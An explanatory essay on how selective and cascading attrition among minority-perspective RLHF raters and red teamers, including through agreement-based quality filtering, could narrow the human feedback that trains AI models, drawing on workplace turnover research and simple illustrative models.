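# Attrition cascades among minority raters and red teamers, and what they do to feedback

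## How raters and red teamers shape AI models, and what counts as an attrition cascade

In an attrition cascade, the departure of some members of a minority makes the remaining members more likely to leave. This matters for AI because companies train chatbots and similar systems partly on human judgment. They pay raters to compare a model's answers, and they ask red teamers to attack the model and report what goes wrong. If people who judge differently from most of their colleagues leave this work faster, and faster still as their numbers fall, the model learns from a narrower group than the one the company hired.

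A rater, or annotator, is someone a company pays or invites to judge AI outputs. A red teamer tries to make a model produce harmful or faulty output so that its developers can fix the fault. A project's pool is all the raters or red teamers available to it at a given time.

### From one judgment to a trained model

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. That makes it fluent, but it also reproduces whatever is harmful or biased in the writing. Developers then adjust the model in a stage they call post-training, where one of the main techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the technique into four steps:

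1. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. If several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their answers, for instance by majority rule.
3. The developers use the results to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs raters would choose.
4. They adjust the language model so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly.

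Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, leave out the last two steps and train the language model on the raters' choices directly.

Preference data record which of two or more outputs a rater chose. Usually, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks a point on a scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes an early project that used an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers before training the reward model. Data reduced this way don't show whether a rater found the rejected answer slightly clumsy or insulting.

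Developers keep collecting new preference labels because models differ in how they write, and comparisons of older models' outputs transfer less well to the current family. A lab therefore can't simply rely on the labels it gathered when its pool of raters was more mixed. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor runs about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and buyers discard more of the early batches for quality reasons. It seems to follow, though Lambert does not draw the inference, that raters who are still working in the later weeks influence the final model more than those who left early.

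Developers use red-team findings in two ways. They can train the model on successful attacks so that those attacks stop working, which *Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes as patching gaps in the model's alignment. They also use the findings when making release decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that input from external testers contributes to the company's risk assessments and launch decisions. One red teamer can document a fault alone, whereas a preference label is one of many thousands and mostly counts through an average. But if nobody on the team thinks to look for a fault, the developers won't know to patch it.

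### Who does the work in 2026

Much of this labor comes through intermediaries. Anthropic uses data work platforms to engage workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so the same channels supply both raters and red teamers. Google has used GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters under a Google contract. Some of GlobalLogic's workers came through staffing agencies and earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues after the agencies took their cut.

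For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. The respondents worked for 28 vendors; 45% were part-time employees, 36% full-time employees and about a fifth independent contractors. Median pay was $15 an hour. Median tenure with the current employer was one year, and only 21% had stayed more than three. The organizers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample may lean towards people with grievances or ties to the union.

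A median tenure of one year suggests that few pools of raters keep the same people for long, but it doesn't show that half of all raters leave within a year. The survey reached people who were still in the job, and a workforce that is growing quickly has short tenures even if hardly anyone quits.

Some specialists are offered much higher pay. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys, and that platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers at AI labs. There are no public figures for the size of the total workforce or for how the work is divided between these experts and the $15-an-hour raters. AWU-CWA and TechEquity estimate the workforce at "likely tens of thousands" for the companies that produce foundation models.

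*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists subject-matter experts, crowdworkers and automated methods as sources of red teaming, including language models that attack other models. The scale of automated red teaming has grown. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Expert humans and external testers also looked for gaps.

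AI models now also do much of the rating. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Model-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones for teaching models to follow instructions. For preference data, academic studies often find AI labels about as good as human ones, but the leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The exact balance of human and AI labels inside those labs is unknown.

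Some of the research Lambert reviews finds that the best mix of human and AI labeling sends hard items to people and the rest to AI. If labs do this, a pool of raters supplies fewer labels than before, but each is for an item whose answer was in doubt. That could make the pool's composition matter more per label, at least when items are hard because people disagree about the answer, not just because finding it takes expertise.

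### Perspective and identity

A minority perspective is a way of judging outputs that differs systematically from that of the pool's majority, whether or not it corresponds to a demographic group. Careless rating does not count, because a rater who clicks at random will often disagree with colleagues but in no consistent direction. The minority share is the fraction of a pool that holds a given minority perspective.

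A person's demographic identity is an imperfect guide to their perspective. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants picked their favorite of four responses to each of 20 everyday chatbot prompts. The researchers had prepared three of the responses to represent opposite poles of a value dimension and a balanced position between them, for instance a religious, a secular and a neutral reply to someone in grief. They then scored people on two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. Most people in every country scored near the middle, but a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four corners. A company that hired one rater from each country could not be sure of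 covering those corners.

This evidence concerns nationality, and other traits may predict more on particular questions. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, cites research in which raters were significantly more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. On that task, losing raters from the targeted group would probably mean losing a perspective.

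Red teamers may be in a minority because of their professional background. The interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that practitioners understood the job in two main ways, which matched their disciplinary training. Those with a background in reinforcement learning, for example, treated it as exploring a space of possible prompts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical fields. A lone linguist among engineers could therefore hold a minority perspective despite being of the same age, sex and nationality.

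A pool can therefore keep its demographic balance and still lose a perspective. Headcounts by gender or ethnicity would not show this loss, so detecting it requires a record of how people judged.

Companies keep one such record, the agreement score, which measures how often a rater's labels match those of other raters, and they often use it to judge quality. Coyne argues that this makes sense when a question has a factual answer or when raters are meant to apply the designers' own standard, but not when raters are supposed to represent the views of a population, since a varied population ought to disagree.

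### Exit rates, selective attrition and cascades

The exit rate here is the chance that a current pool member leaves within the next month. Leaving includes resigning, being dismissed and no longer logging in, since in each case the person stops providing judgments.

Suppose a company has a pool of 100 raters, 20 of whom hold a minority perspective, and replaces nobody who leaves. If both groups have a monthly exit rate of 5%, about 11 minority and 43 majority raters remain after a year. Under this equal attrition, the pool shrinks by nearly half, but the minority share stays at 20%.

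Selective attrition occurs when people who would have given different answers leave at different rates. If a pool starts with 20 minority and 80 majority raters, and each month 8% of the minority and 4% of the majority leave, then after twelve months about 7 minority raters (20 × 0.92¹²) and 49 majority raters (80 × 0.96¹²) remain. The minority share has fallen from 20% to 13%. In this example, nobody leaves in response to anyone else's departure, so each remaining minority rater's monthly chance of leaving stays at 8% however many others have left.

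For a cascade, the exit rate has to respond to the losses. One simple rule sets the minority's monthly rate at

8% × (0.20 / current minority share),

so that it starts at 8% and doubles if the share falls by half. The majority's rate stays at 4%.

| Month | Minority left, constant 8% | Share | Minority left, cascade | Share | Minority exit rate in cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20% | 8% |
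| 6 | 12.1 | 16.2% | 11.5 | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| 12 | 7.4 | 13.0% | 5.2 | 9.6% | 16.7% |
| 18 | 4.5 | 10.4% | 0.6 | 1.7% | 97% |

After a year, the pool has lost only about two more minority raters under the cascade than under constant selective attrition, a gap that chance alone could easily produce in groups this small. By month 19, however, no minority raters remain under the cascade, while about four would remain under the constant rate.

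Counting resignations would not reveal the difference either. Under the cascade rule, the expected number of minority departures falls from 1.6 in the first month to 0.9 in the twelfth because fewer people are left, even though the departure rate among those remaining rises.

The rule is an illustration and does not come from data on raters. It produces a cascade only if the minority at first leaves at a higher rate than the majority. If the majority also left at 8%, the minority's share would stay at 20% and its attrition rate would never rise. A rule based on the number of like-minded colleagues, instead of their share, could start a cascade even if both groups left at the same rate. Researchers who study minorities in groups use the term "critical mass" for a size or share above which a minority's position changes, for instance in its staying power or influence. Whether size or share is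 the right measure for raters is an open question.

Whether a cascade continues also depends on the recruitment rule, which is how a company chooses replacements for people who leave. A fixed quota for people with the minority perspective would keep their share from falling and so interrupt the cascade in the table. Hiring by referral could let the share keep falling if the remaining raters mostly recommend people who judge as they do.

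Attrition is a cascade only if the losses themselves raise the exit rate. A rising rate is not enough to establish one, because the rise may have a cause unrelated to earlier departures, as when a vendor cuts pay in month six and minority raters then leave faster.

### What has been studied directly

No known study measures an attrition cascade in a rater pool or a red team. One may exist, perhaps inside a vendor or a lab, but the published evidence so far is indirect and comes from ordinary workplaces, crowdwork and formal models.

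Missing data partly explains the gap. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. They don't reliably include rater IDs, and they usually lack a history of what each rater had seen before. Without stable IDs, outside researchers can't tell whether a rater left or just labeled nothing that week. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The lack of a documented cascade is therefore weak evidence that cascades don't happen.

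There are three competing accounts of why minority raters leave. The first is that people leave because others like them have left, which makes the work lonelier or their own dissent harder to sustain. The second is that quality control and retraining push out the remaining minority raters, who look more and more like bad raters as the colleagues who agreed with them leave. The third is that raters leave individually because of pay, workload and lack of tasks, and that their departures are largely unrelated.

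## The view that people leave when others like them have left

The first account of why minority raters leave starts with the experience of being one of a few. In the 1970s, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied women in a large American corporation. She argued in *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977) that many of their difficulties came from being rare there, and that any other small minority would face the same ones. Kanter called a group skewed when one kind of person makes up about 15% of it or less, and called the members of that minority tokens.

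Tokens are more visible than their colleagues. Other people take what they do as typical of everyone like them, so tokens feel constant pressure to perform. Their presence also makes the majority more aware of its own shared habits, which its members then exaggerate, leaving the token outside. Colleagues also tend to fit tokens into stereotyped roles. Kanter expected these pressures to ease as the minority grew, because its members could become allies and the majority would start to see them as individuals. Broome, Conley and Krawiec (2011) point out in *Does Critical Mass Matter?* that she also thought absolute numbers mattered, since two tokens are not always enough to form an alliance.

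Kanter wrote more about working conditions than about resignations. In *The Effects of Gender Composition in Academic Departments on Faculty Turnover*, Tolbert, Simons and colleagues (1995) infer from her account that if isolation and scrutiny ease as a minority grows, resignations and dismissals should both become rarer. The same reasoning implies an attrition cascade when a minority shrinks, since each departure leaves the remaining members more isolated and more scrutinized. In the earlier example of constant selective attrition, the minority share fell from 20% to 13% in a year, so the minority would enter Kanter's skewed range before anyone had reacted to another person's departure.

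The tokens Kanter studied looked different from their colleagues and saw those colleagues every day. A rater's minority perspective can be invisible to others, and a rater who works alone at home may never learn that a like-minded colleague has left. The research below mostly concerns race and gender, so applying it to raters is an inference.

### Exit rates and colleagues of the same race

Some of the best evidence on actual departures comes from a 2004 study by Sørensen, who followed the job histories of new hires in many work groups within one firm, so differences between employers could not affect the comparison. New hires who joined a group with few colleagues of their own race were more likely to leave, and their exit rate rose further if the share of such colleagues fell after they joined. *Racial Peer Effects at Work* (Fietz and Schmeißer, 2024) summarizes the effect as a 3.5% lower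 probability that a new hire would quit for each additional coworker of the same race.

Zatzick, Elvira and Cohen (2003), in *When is More Better?*, studied Asian, Black and Hispanic employees of a large organization. They were less likely to quit when more of the employees in their job shared their race, and also when more of those one level above did. According to Fietz and Schmeißer, a rise of 10 percentage points in the same-race share went with a 7.4% lower rate of quitting. The relationship was steepest where the share was very small, which fits Kanter well. In a cascade, this means that each departure makes the people who remain more likely to quit, and by a larger amount than the one before.

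Both studies concern single organizations, and rating is often low-paid work with little prospect of promotion. A closer match might be the national retailer that Leonard and Levine studied, which had more than 70,000 employees at over 800 workplaces. Newswise's *Study finds weak link between workplace diversity and turnover* reports that the retailer's employees quit more often if fewer of their colleagues were of their own race, although staff diversity had little effect on average turnover. Among these part-time, unskilled workers, turnover was only 0.8 percentage points lower where the share of same-race colleagues was 10 percentage points higher.

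These are correlations, and a bad manager could produce all of them. If a manager treats Black employees poorly, few will join and those who do will leave quickly, even if none of them is reacting to another's departure.

### Why losses are hard to reverse

Sørensen also found that exit rates rose when same-race representation fell, but did not fall when it rose. Employees who had started out as tokens stayed less attached to the firm even after more people like them arrived. Groups became more stable mainly because newer cohorts, who had joined when representation was higher, gradually replaced the older ones.

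Suppose a woman joins a pool of raters in which 20% share her perspective, and her monthly chance of leaving is 8%. The share then drops to 10%, and her chance of leaving rises to 10%. The company hires enough similar people to bring the share back to 20%. If she reacts as Sørensen's new hires did, her chance of leaving stays at 10%, while the newcomers, who have only known a share of 20%, start at 8%. The group's exit rate therefore stays above 8% after its share recovers, and it falls back only as newcomers come to outnumber the people who lived through the drop.

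Under this pattern, random dips in the minority share would also do lasting damage. In a small pool, the share varies by chance from month to month. Each dip would make current members more likely to leave, even after the share recovered. But quick turnover limits how long this effect lasts, because the people who remember a dip may soon be a small part of the pool.

Employers may also find it harder to hire into a depleted group. Fietz and Schmeißer found that Brazilian work groups that had lost a non-white worker made fewer non-white hires afterwards than groups that had lost a white one, by about 2 percentage points. Three years later, their non-white share was still about 11 points lower. Referrals can have a similar effect, because a shrinking minority has fewer people left to recommend anyone. Mouw (2002), in *The Effect of Spatial Distance and Employee Referrals on Interfirm Racial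 Segregation*, estimated that hiring through employee referrals cut the probability of hiring a Black worker by 75% in firms that were less than 10% Black.

### Deaths, random teams and contagion

The Brazilian study comes closest to directly testing whether losing a similar colleague makes people leave. Fietz and Schmeißer used employment records to identify 48,676 workers who had died unexpectedly, excluding deaths from work accidents and anyone who had taken sick leave in the previous two years. They followed 413,061 colleagues who did the same occupation at the same workplace, in groups of at most 30. Among groups with the same initial racial make-up, they compared those that had lost a white worker with those that had lost a non-white worker. Every group had lost someone, so grief and extra work can't easily explain a difference between them.

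Over the following three years, non-white workers were on average 1.1 percentage points less likely to be with their employer if the colleague who died was non-white. White workers showed no significant reaction. The effect came from quitting. The share of non-white workers who had quit rose by 0.6 points from a base of 6%, while layoffs did not change significantly. Those who found new jobs tended to join groups with a larger non-white share than the one they had left. These results support the first account over the second, at least in Brazil, because layoffs would probably have risen if employers had been pushing out the remaining non-white workers.

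Some details suggest that raters might react more strongly than the average worker. The effect appeared in white-collar but not blue-collar occupations. It was weaker in jobs that involved more teamwork, and largest among people who had not worked alongside the deceased for long. Rating is desk work that people often do alone and for short periods. But the Brazilian workers shared a workplace and could see who was there, which raters may not be able to do.

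Other details fit the account badly. Changes in the gender balance had no effect on whether women or men stayed. Non-white women left more often after losing a non-white man or a white woman than after losing a white man, but the loss of another non-white woman had no significant effect on them. If people leave because someone like them has left, that loss should have had the largest effect. Fietz and Schmeißer offer no simple explanation for this result.

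The overall effect is also small. The average group had 8.5 remaining workers, of whom about three would be non-white at the sample's overall share. If each of the three becomes 1.1 percentage points more likely to leave, one loss leads to about 0.03 further departures. Non-white workers cluster in the same workplaces, so a typical loss would affect more than three people. But even in a group of 30 where everyone else is non-white, one loss would lead to only about a third of a further departure. A chain of departures therefore dies out quickly unless something else is already driving people away.

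Estimates based on deaths may understate the knock-on effect of ordinary departures. Someone who quits can tell former colleagues about a better job and help them get it, which someone who has died can't do. Fietz and Schmeißer count this as an advantage of studying deaths, because they wanted to isolate the effect of a group's composition. But an attrition cascade includes any departure caused by an earlier one, whether the remaining minority raters leave because they feel alone or because a friend has found them better work on another platform.

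Research on turnover contagion has studied this process more generally. In 1986 Krackhardt and Porter described a "snowball effect" in three fast-food restaurants, where resignations clustered among employees with similar positions in the staff's communication network. In 2009 Felps and colleagues studied 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company. People were more likely to quit if their coworkers were looking for other jobs or had weak ties to their current one, so the influence can begin before anyone has left. Neither study is about minorities. They suggest that departures spread between people who are in contact or hold similar positions, which would produce a minority cascade only if raters with the same perspective also know each other or do the same kind of work. Some of the clustering may also come from the managers and local job market that coworkers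 share, rather than from influence.

Linos, Mobasseri and Roussille (2023), in *Intersectional Peer Effects at Work*, found a much larger effect of colleagues' race than the Brazilian study did. They followed 9,037 inexperienced new hires at a professional services firm from 2014 to 2020. A human resources manager assigned new hires to their first project teams without consulting them or their managers, so who worked with whom within an office and department was close to random. For Black women, a 20.8 percentage point increase in the share of white coworkers on their first team raised the chance of leaving within two years by 15.8 points.

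This study varied people's starting teams, not whether a colleague left, so it's evidence for only part of the cascade. Black women who had started on whiter teams were later more likely to get a low-performance label and reported fewer billable hours, and both predicted leaving among all employees. Some of the effect of colleagues may therefore have come through the firm's own ratings of its staff, which is closer to the view that quality control pushes people out than to the first account.

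### When small numbers don't drive people out

Whiter teams had no significant effect on whether Black men, Hispanic men or Hispanic women left that firm, though these groups were about as rare there as Black women, so rarity alone can't explain the effect on Black women. Critics of Kanter made the same point long before. Zimmer (1988), in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, argued that scarcity explains little about how men treat women at work unless we also consider sexism. Yoder (1991) reviewed the empirical research and concluded that the effects Kanter described occur only for token women in occupations that people consider inappropriate for women. Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues (2006), in *Tokens in the Tower*, tested Kanter's theory on men and women in academia, and in the first of their studies the sex ratio affected only one measure.

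It seems to follow that a rater pool could contain many small minorities that are in no danger of a cascade. For example, the few raters who prefer short answers may not be treated as outsiders by the majority who prefer long ones. If the workplace findings carry over, I would expect one departure to lead to others mainly among raters whose group already has low standing with colleagues or managers.

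Tolbert and colleagues found evidence against the cascade. They followed 50 American sociology departments from 1977 to 1988, when women's average share of the faculty rose from 14% to 21%. Turnover among women increased as their share grew, and began to decline only once the share reached about 35–40%. They favor an explanation based on competition, in which a very small minority threatens nobody but a growing one provokes hostility until it is large enough to defend itself. If raters behaved this way, members of a shrinking minority would become less likely to leave as their numbers fell, and the cascade would stop itself.

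Zatzick and colleagues found the opposite at low minority shares, and I don't think the two results can be fully reconciled. The setting may explain part of the difference. Members of an academic department help decide who gets hired and promoted, so a growing minority could take over decisions that the majority used to control. Raters don't usually have that power over each other's jobs.

The majority may react as well. *Being Different* (Tsui, Egan and O'Reilly, 1992) surveyed 1,705 people in 151 work groups and measured their commitment, their absences and whether they intended to stay. People who differed more from their group were less attached to it, but a mixed group had a larger effect on whites and men than on non-whites and women. If intentions turned into departures, the majority would be the first to leave a mixed group, and the minority share would rise. There is little sign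 of this in the Brazilian data. In groups of at most ten, white workers were more likely to stay after a non-white colleague died than after a white one did, which would widen the gap between the two exit rates.

*Being Different* also gives a reason to take the first account seriously for people who work apart. Tsui and colleagues argue that people can identify with a group without interacting with its members, and can consider whether they belong based on who else is in it. A rater might do this after reading a worker forum or a set of guidelines, though nobody seems to have tested this.

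### Critical mass, for staying and for influence

Kanter's account encouraged researchers to look for a critical mass. The size a minority needs for its members to stay is easily confused with the size it needs to change what the group does. Drude Dahlerup, who applied the idea to women in Scandinavian politics, is associated with a figure of 30%. According to Broome and colleagues, she at first expected a critical mass to change both working conditions and policy, but later kept only the claim about working conditions.

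The often-quoted figure of 25% comes from experiments on influence, published in 2018. Centola and colleagues had small online groups settle on a name for a pictured face, then introduced people who persistently used a different name. The new name tended to take over once these people made up about a quarter of the group. The experiments did not measure whether members of a minority quit, so a company can't use them to work out how many minority raters it needs to keep the rest. Raters who label alone also have little chance to persuade each other. Raters in a 20% minority could be content to stay and still be outvoted every time.

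Broome and colleagues interviewed 48 corporate directors and other insiders and found limited support for either kind of critical mass. Some women said having more women on the board made them more comfortable, and respondents described the strain of being the only one. But many were proud of being the first and only, and all said they could do the job effectively on their own. The interviews gave little sign that having more women led to different decisions. I would give this little weight as evidence about leaving, because people who reach a boardroom after years as the only woman or minority member are the ones who did not quit.

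The studies of departures also don't establish a threshold below which people suddenly start to leave. Zatzick and colleagues found a curve that is steeper at low shares. Tolbert and colleagues' data has a turning point at 35–40%, but below it, a fall in the group's share goes with less turnover. In Brazil, the effect was statistically significant only where non-white workers were already numerous, and Fietz and Schmeißer note that tokenism would not predict this. Their estimate for groups that were less than a quarter non-white was nearly the same as for groups that were 50–75% non-white, but they had too few people in the groups with the lower share to be confident of it.

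A cascade doesn't need a threshold, however. In the earlier cascade example, the minority's exit rate rose smoothly as its share fell, and that was enough to make the decline speed up.

How much attrition speeds up depends on how strongly the minority reacts to others leaving. The table uses the earlier pool of 100 raters and changes only the strength of that reaction. The second row uses the Brazilian estimate, in which a fall of 6.8 percentage points in the non-white share raised the rate of leaving by 2.1%. The third uses the result for Black women in the professional services firm. The published gaps imply that about 26% of them left within two years. A change of 20.8 points in the team's make-up adds 15.8 points to that figure, which makes the rate of leaving nearly 80% higher. The last row uses the invented rule from the earlier example.

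| Reaction to a falling share | Minority left after 12 months | Minority left after 18 months | Monthly exit rate at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 4.5 | 8% |
| As in the Brazilian study | 7.3 | 4.4 | 8.2% |
| As for Black women in the US firm | 6.5 | 3.3 | 11% |
| Invented rule | 5.2 | 0.6 | 97% |

These projections give only a rough sense of scale. They assume that a proportional change in the rate of leaving carries over from employees to raters and from years to months, and they treat the share of white coworkers as if it were the share of raters with the majority perspective. If minority raters had left at the majority's rate of 4% a month, 9.6 of the 20 would remain after 18 months. The constant gap between 8% and 4% therefore accounts for the loss of about five minority raters, and the strongest reaction measured in these workplaces accounts for the loss of about one more.

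## The view that quality control and retraining push out the minority that remains

An attrition cascade could also happen among raters who never meet and don't know that others have left. Vendors often judge raters by how often they agree with other raters, so a rater's score tends to fall when like-minded colleagues leave. If the vendor drops raters with low scores, each departure makes the next one more likely.

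A similar loop could run through the model. A company that keeps retraining its model on whoever still gives feedback will fit the majority slightly better each time and the minority slightly worse, and a worse product gives the minority a reason to leave. (Vendors also talk about retraining raters, meaning that they coach people with low scores. Here the word refers to the model.)

### How agreement scores work

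The simplest agreement score is the share of items on which two raters chose the same label. It overstates agreement when there are few labels to choose from, since two people who click at random between two answers will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, give the formula as

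κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters match on 70% of items and would match on 50% by chance, their kappa (κ) is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. To score a single rater, a vendor can compute that person's kappa with each of the other raters and take the average, called the mean pairwise kappa.

CrowdTruth, a more elaborate method, multiplies two scores for each rater. One measures how closely the rater's labels resemble those of other raters, and the other measures how often the rater agrees with the combined label for each item. Disagreeing about an ambiguous item lowers a rater's score less than disagreeing about a clear one.

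MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, assumes that every item has one correct label. In its statistical model, a rater either gives that label or is spamming, in which case the label comes from the rater's habits, such as mostly clicking "No". MACE estimates each rater's competence, the probability that they give the correct label. It has no category for a rater who read the item carefully and judged it differently.

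A low score can lead a project to remove the rater or filter out labels. Klie and colleagues examined 314 publications that introduced text datasets and reported human annotation or validation. About 13% reported removing raters from the team, and 9% reported filtering labels by agreement. These are minimum figures for academic work, because many publications say little about quality control. Commercial vendors may be stricter.

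Filtering for agreement can remove a large share of the annotations in preference data. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five people rated each sample, and the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most. The vendor also discarded the work of raters whom it considered untrusted or whose agreement with others was consistently low. Together, these steps excluded about half of all annotations, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also kept the three closest ratings, and dropped samples on which even those three differed widely.

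A rater whose labels are deleted may still get further work, and neither publication gives figures for who did. But the rater's judgments stop reaching the model whether the project deletes the labels or dismisses the rater.

There is also no natural pass mark. Klie and colleagues list several published scales for good agreement and note that the boundaries are arbitrary, without theoretical foundation. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each rater in two preference datasets. In HelpSteer2 the scores range from 0.479 to 0.699, so a vendor that required 0.70 would have dismissed every rater.

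### A pass mark that gets harder as colleagues leave

Suppose a vendor's raters choose between pairs of answers. Raters with the same perspective always agree, and the minority and majority disagree on 40% of items. For each item, the vendor compares a rater's choice with that of a random colleague. If p is the minority share, a minority rater's expected agreement is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4p.

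A majority rater's expected agreement is 1 − 0.4p, which is always higher as long as p is below one half.

If the vendor's cut-off is 0.70, minority raters score 0.72 and pass when they make up 30% of the pool. At 25% they score exactly 0.70, and at 20% they score 0.68 and fail, even though their own work is the same in all three cases. The critical mass in this pool is therefore 25%, which matches the 25% from the experiments on influence only because of the numbers chosen here.

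Real scores also depend partly on luck, because a vendor checks only some items. Suppose it scores each rater on 100 items at every review, dismisses anyone who scores below 0.70 and replaces nobody. The pool starts with 30 minority and 70 majority raters.

| Review | Minority raters before review | Minority share | Expected agreement | Chance that a minority rater fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30% | 0.72 | 28% |
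| 2 | 21.5 | 23.5% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 3 | 10.6 | 13.2% | 0.65 | 81% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.8% | 0.61 | 96% |

The majority scores 0.88 or more throughout, so almost none of its members fail. The minority starts above the cut-off but is gone after four reviews. Lambert describes contracts with weekly deliveries, and if a vendor also reviewed its raters weekly, the minority would be gone in a month. Scoring 1,000 items instead of 100 reduces the failure rate at the first review to about 7%, but chance still brings the minority down to 25% after two reviews, and the fourth removes nearly everyone left.

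This is a much faster cascade than the workplace evidence on isolation would suggest. It does depend on the numbers. If the two groups disagree on a fraction d of items and the cut-off is c, the minority needs a share of at least

1 − (1 − c) / d.

With a cut-off of 0.70, minority raters who disagree with the majority on less than 30% of items pass on average, however few of them there are. Those who disagree on more than 60% fail immediately if they make up less than half of the raters. Between those values, whether a minority rater passes depends on how many like-minded colleagues are left.

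It's hard to say how many real perspectives fall in this range. Munir and colleagues cite research in which disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones reached 71%, and an experiment in which changing the members of a simulated jury altered only 14% of toxicity classifications, although much of the disagreement between jurors doesn't show up in a verdict.

A gap of 15 percentage points would have the same effect as the 40-point gap above if raters sometimes disagreed with people who share their perspective, as real raters do. Suppose like-minded raters agree on 80% of items and other pairs agree on 65%. A minority rater then scores 0.65 + 0.15p, where p is the minority share, and reaches 0.70 only if that share is at least a third.

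Some vendors may instead remove a fixed percentage of raters with the lowest scores. In the same pool of 30 minority and 70 majority raters, if luck plays no part, removing the bottom 5% at each review takes five minority raters the first time and slightly fewer each time after that. No minority share is large enough to be safe, since someone is always at the bottom. The last minority raters are removed at the seventh review, and a remaining member's chance of removal rises from 17% at the first review to 52% at the sixth. The chance rises because each review removes a similar number from a shrinking group, and it would rise even if the departures had no effect on anyone's score.

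### When the standard stays fixed

A vendor can also check raters' work against a gold standard, a fixed set of reference answers. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes an earlier dataset whose creators discarded all work by people who matched less than 70% of the gold standard. A minority rater might fail such a test, but a colleague's departure wouldn't change the result. This kind of quality control can therefore cause selective attrition, but not a cascade unless the vendor updates the gold standard using the pool's own labels.

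Quality control can still keep the minority from recovering its numbers. To rate images for the dataset in *HPSv3* (2025), applicants had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who agrees with the artists 80% of the time has a 63% chance of passing, compared with 5% for someone who agrees 60% of the time. If replacements for departing raters must pass a test like this, few will hold the minority perspective, even if many people who hold it apply.

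Monitoring by experts may be more common in industry than comparing raters with each other. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes it as the main method now used for quality control of preference data. The paper proposes measuring self-consistency instead, meaning whether a rater gives the same answer when asked again. A careful dissenter does as well on this measure as anyone else, so the cascade in the table could not start.

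But filtering by self-consistency can also shift the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many answers never expressed a real preference, which is also a reason for vendors to filter raters somehow. A vendor that dismissed nobody would leave careless answers in the reward model's training data. But as Coyne argues, raters hired to represent a varied population ought to disagree, so for them low agreement isn't a sign of careless work.

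### What agreement filters remove in practice

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether agreement filters remove spammers or people who disagree. They needed data that still included known spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and the people who collected the data had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers about their work, and 40 of the respondents were spammers.

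The researchers ranked raters by mean pairwise kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE, and removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers. As a baseline, they also removed raters at random. After each step, they compared the average label for each item with the average among the genuine raters.

With every method, removing more than about 5% of raters moved the labels away from those of the genuine raters. Most methods also reduced the variety of answers, CrowdTruth most quickly. On the crowdworker survey, no filter classified spammers more accurately than keeping every rater. On the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE were more accurate than keeping every rater only when they removed less than 10% of raters, and they worked best at 2–4%.

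A five percent allowance comes to only about six people in the first dataset and ten in the second, so even a perfect filter that stopped there would miss most of the spammers. A vendor that tries to remove every spammer with these methods will also remove genuine raters.

This happens because real spammers don't behave as the methods assume. Most gave answers that looked much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, whereas agreement filters work best against random clicking. A person who always picks the most popular answer can match other raters fairly often. In the researchers' simulations, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to catch such spammers. A careless rater can therefore outscore someone who reads every item and holds an unusual view.

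This is good evidence for one step of the cascade, that agreement filters can mistake dissent for bad work, but not for the rest. Fleisig and colleagues filtered each dataset after the work was finished and didn't follow the raters afterwards, so they couldn't see whether removing some dissenters lowered other dissenters' scores enough for a second review to flag them. They also didn't sort the genuine raters by perspective, so the people removed may have held many unrelated views, in which case losing one would have little effect on another's score. The spammer labels came from earlier quality checks, which may have been wrong about some people.

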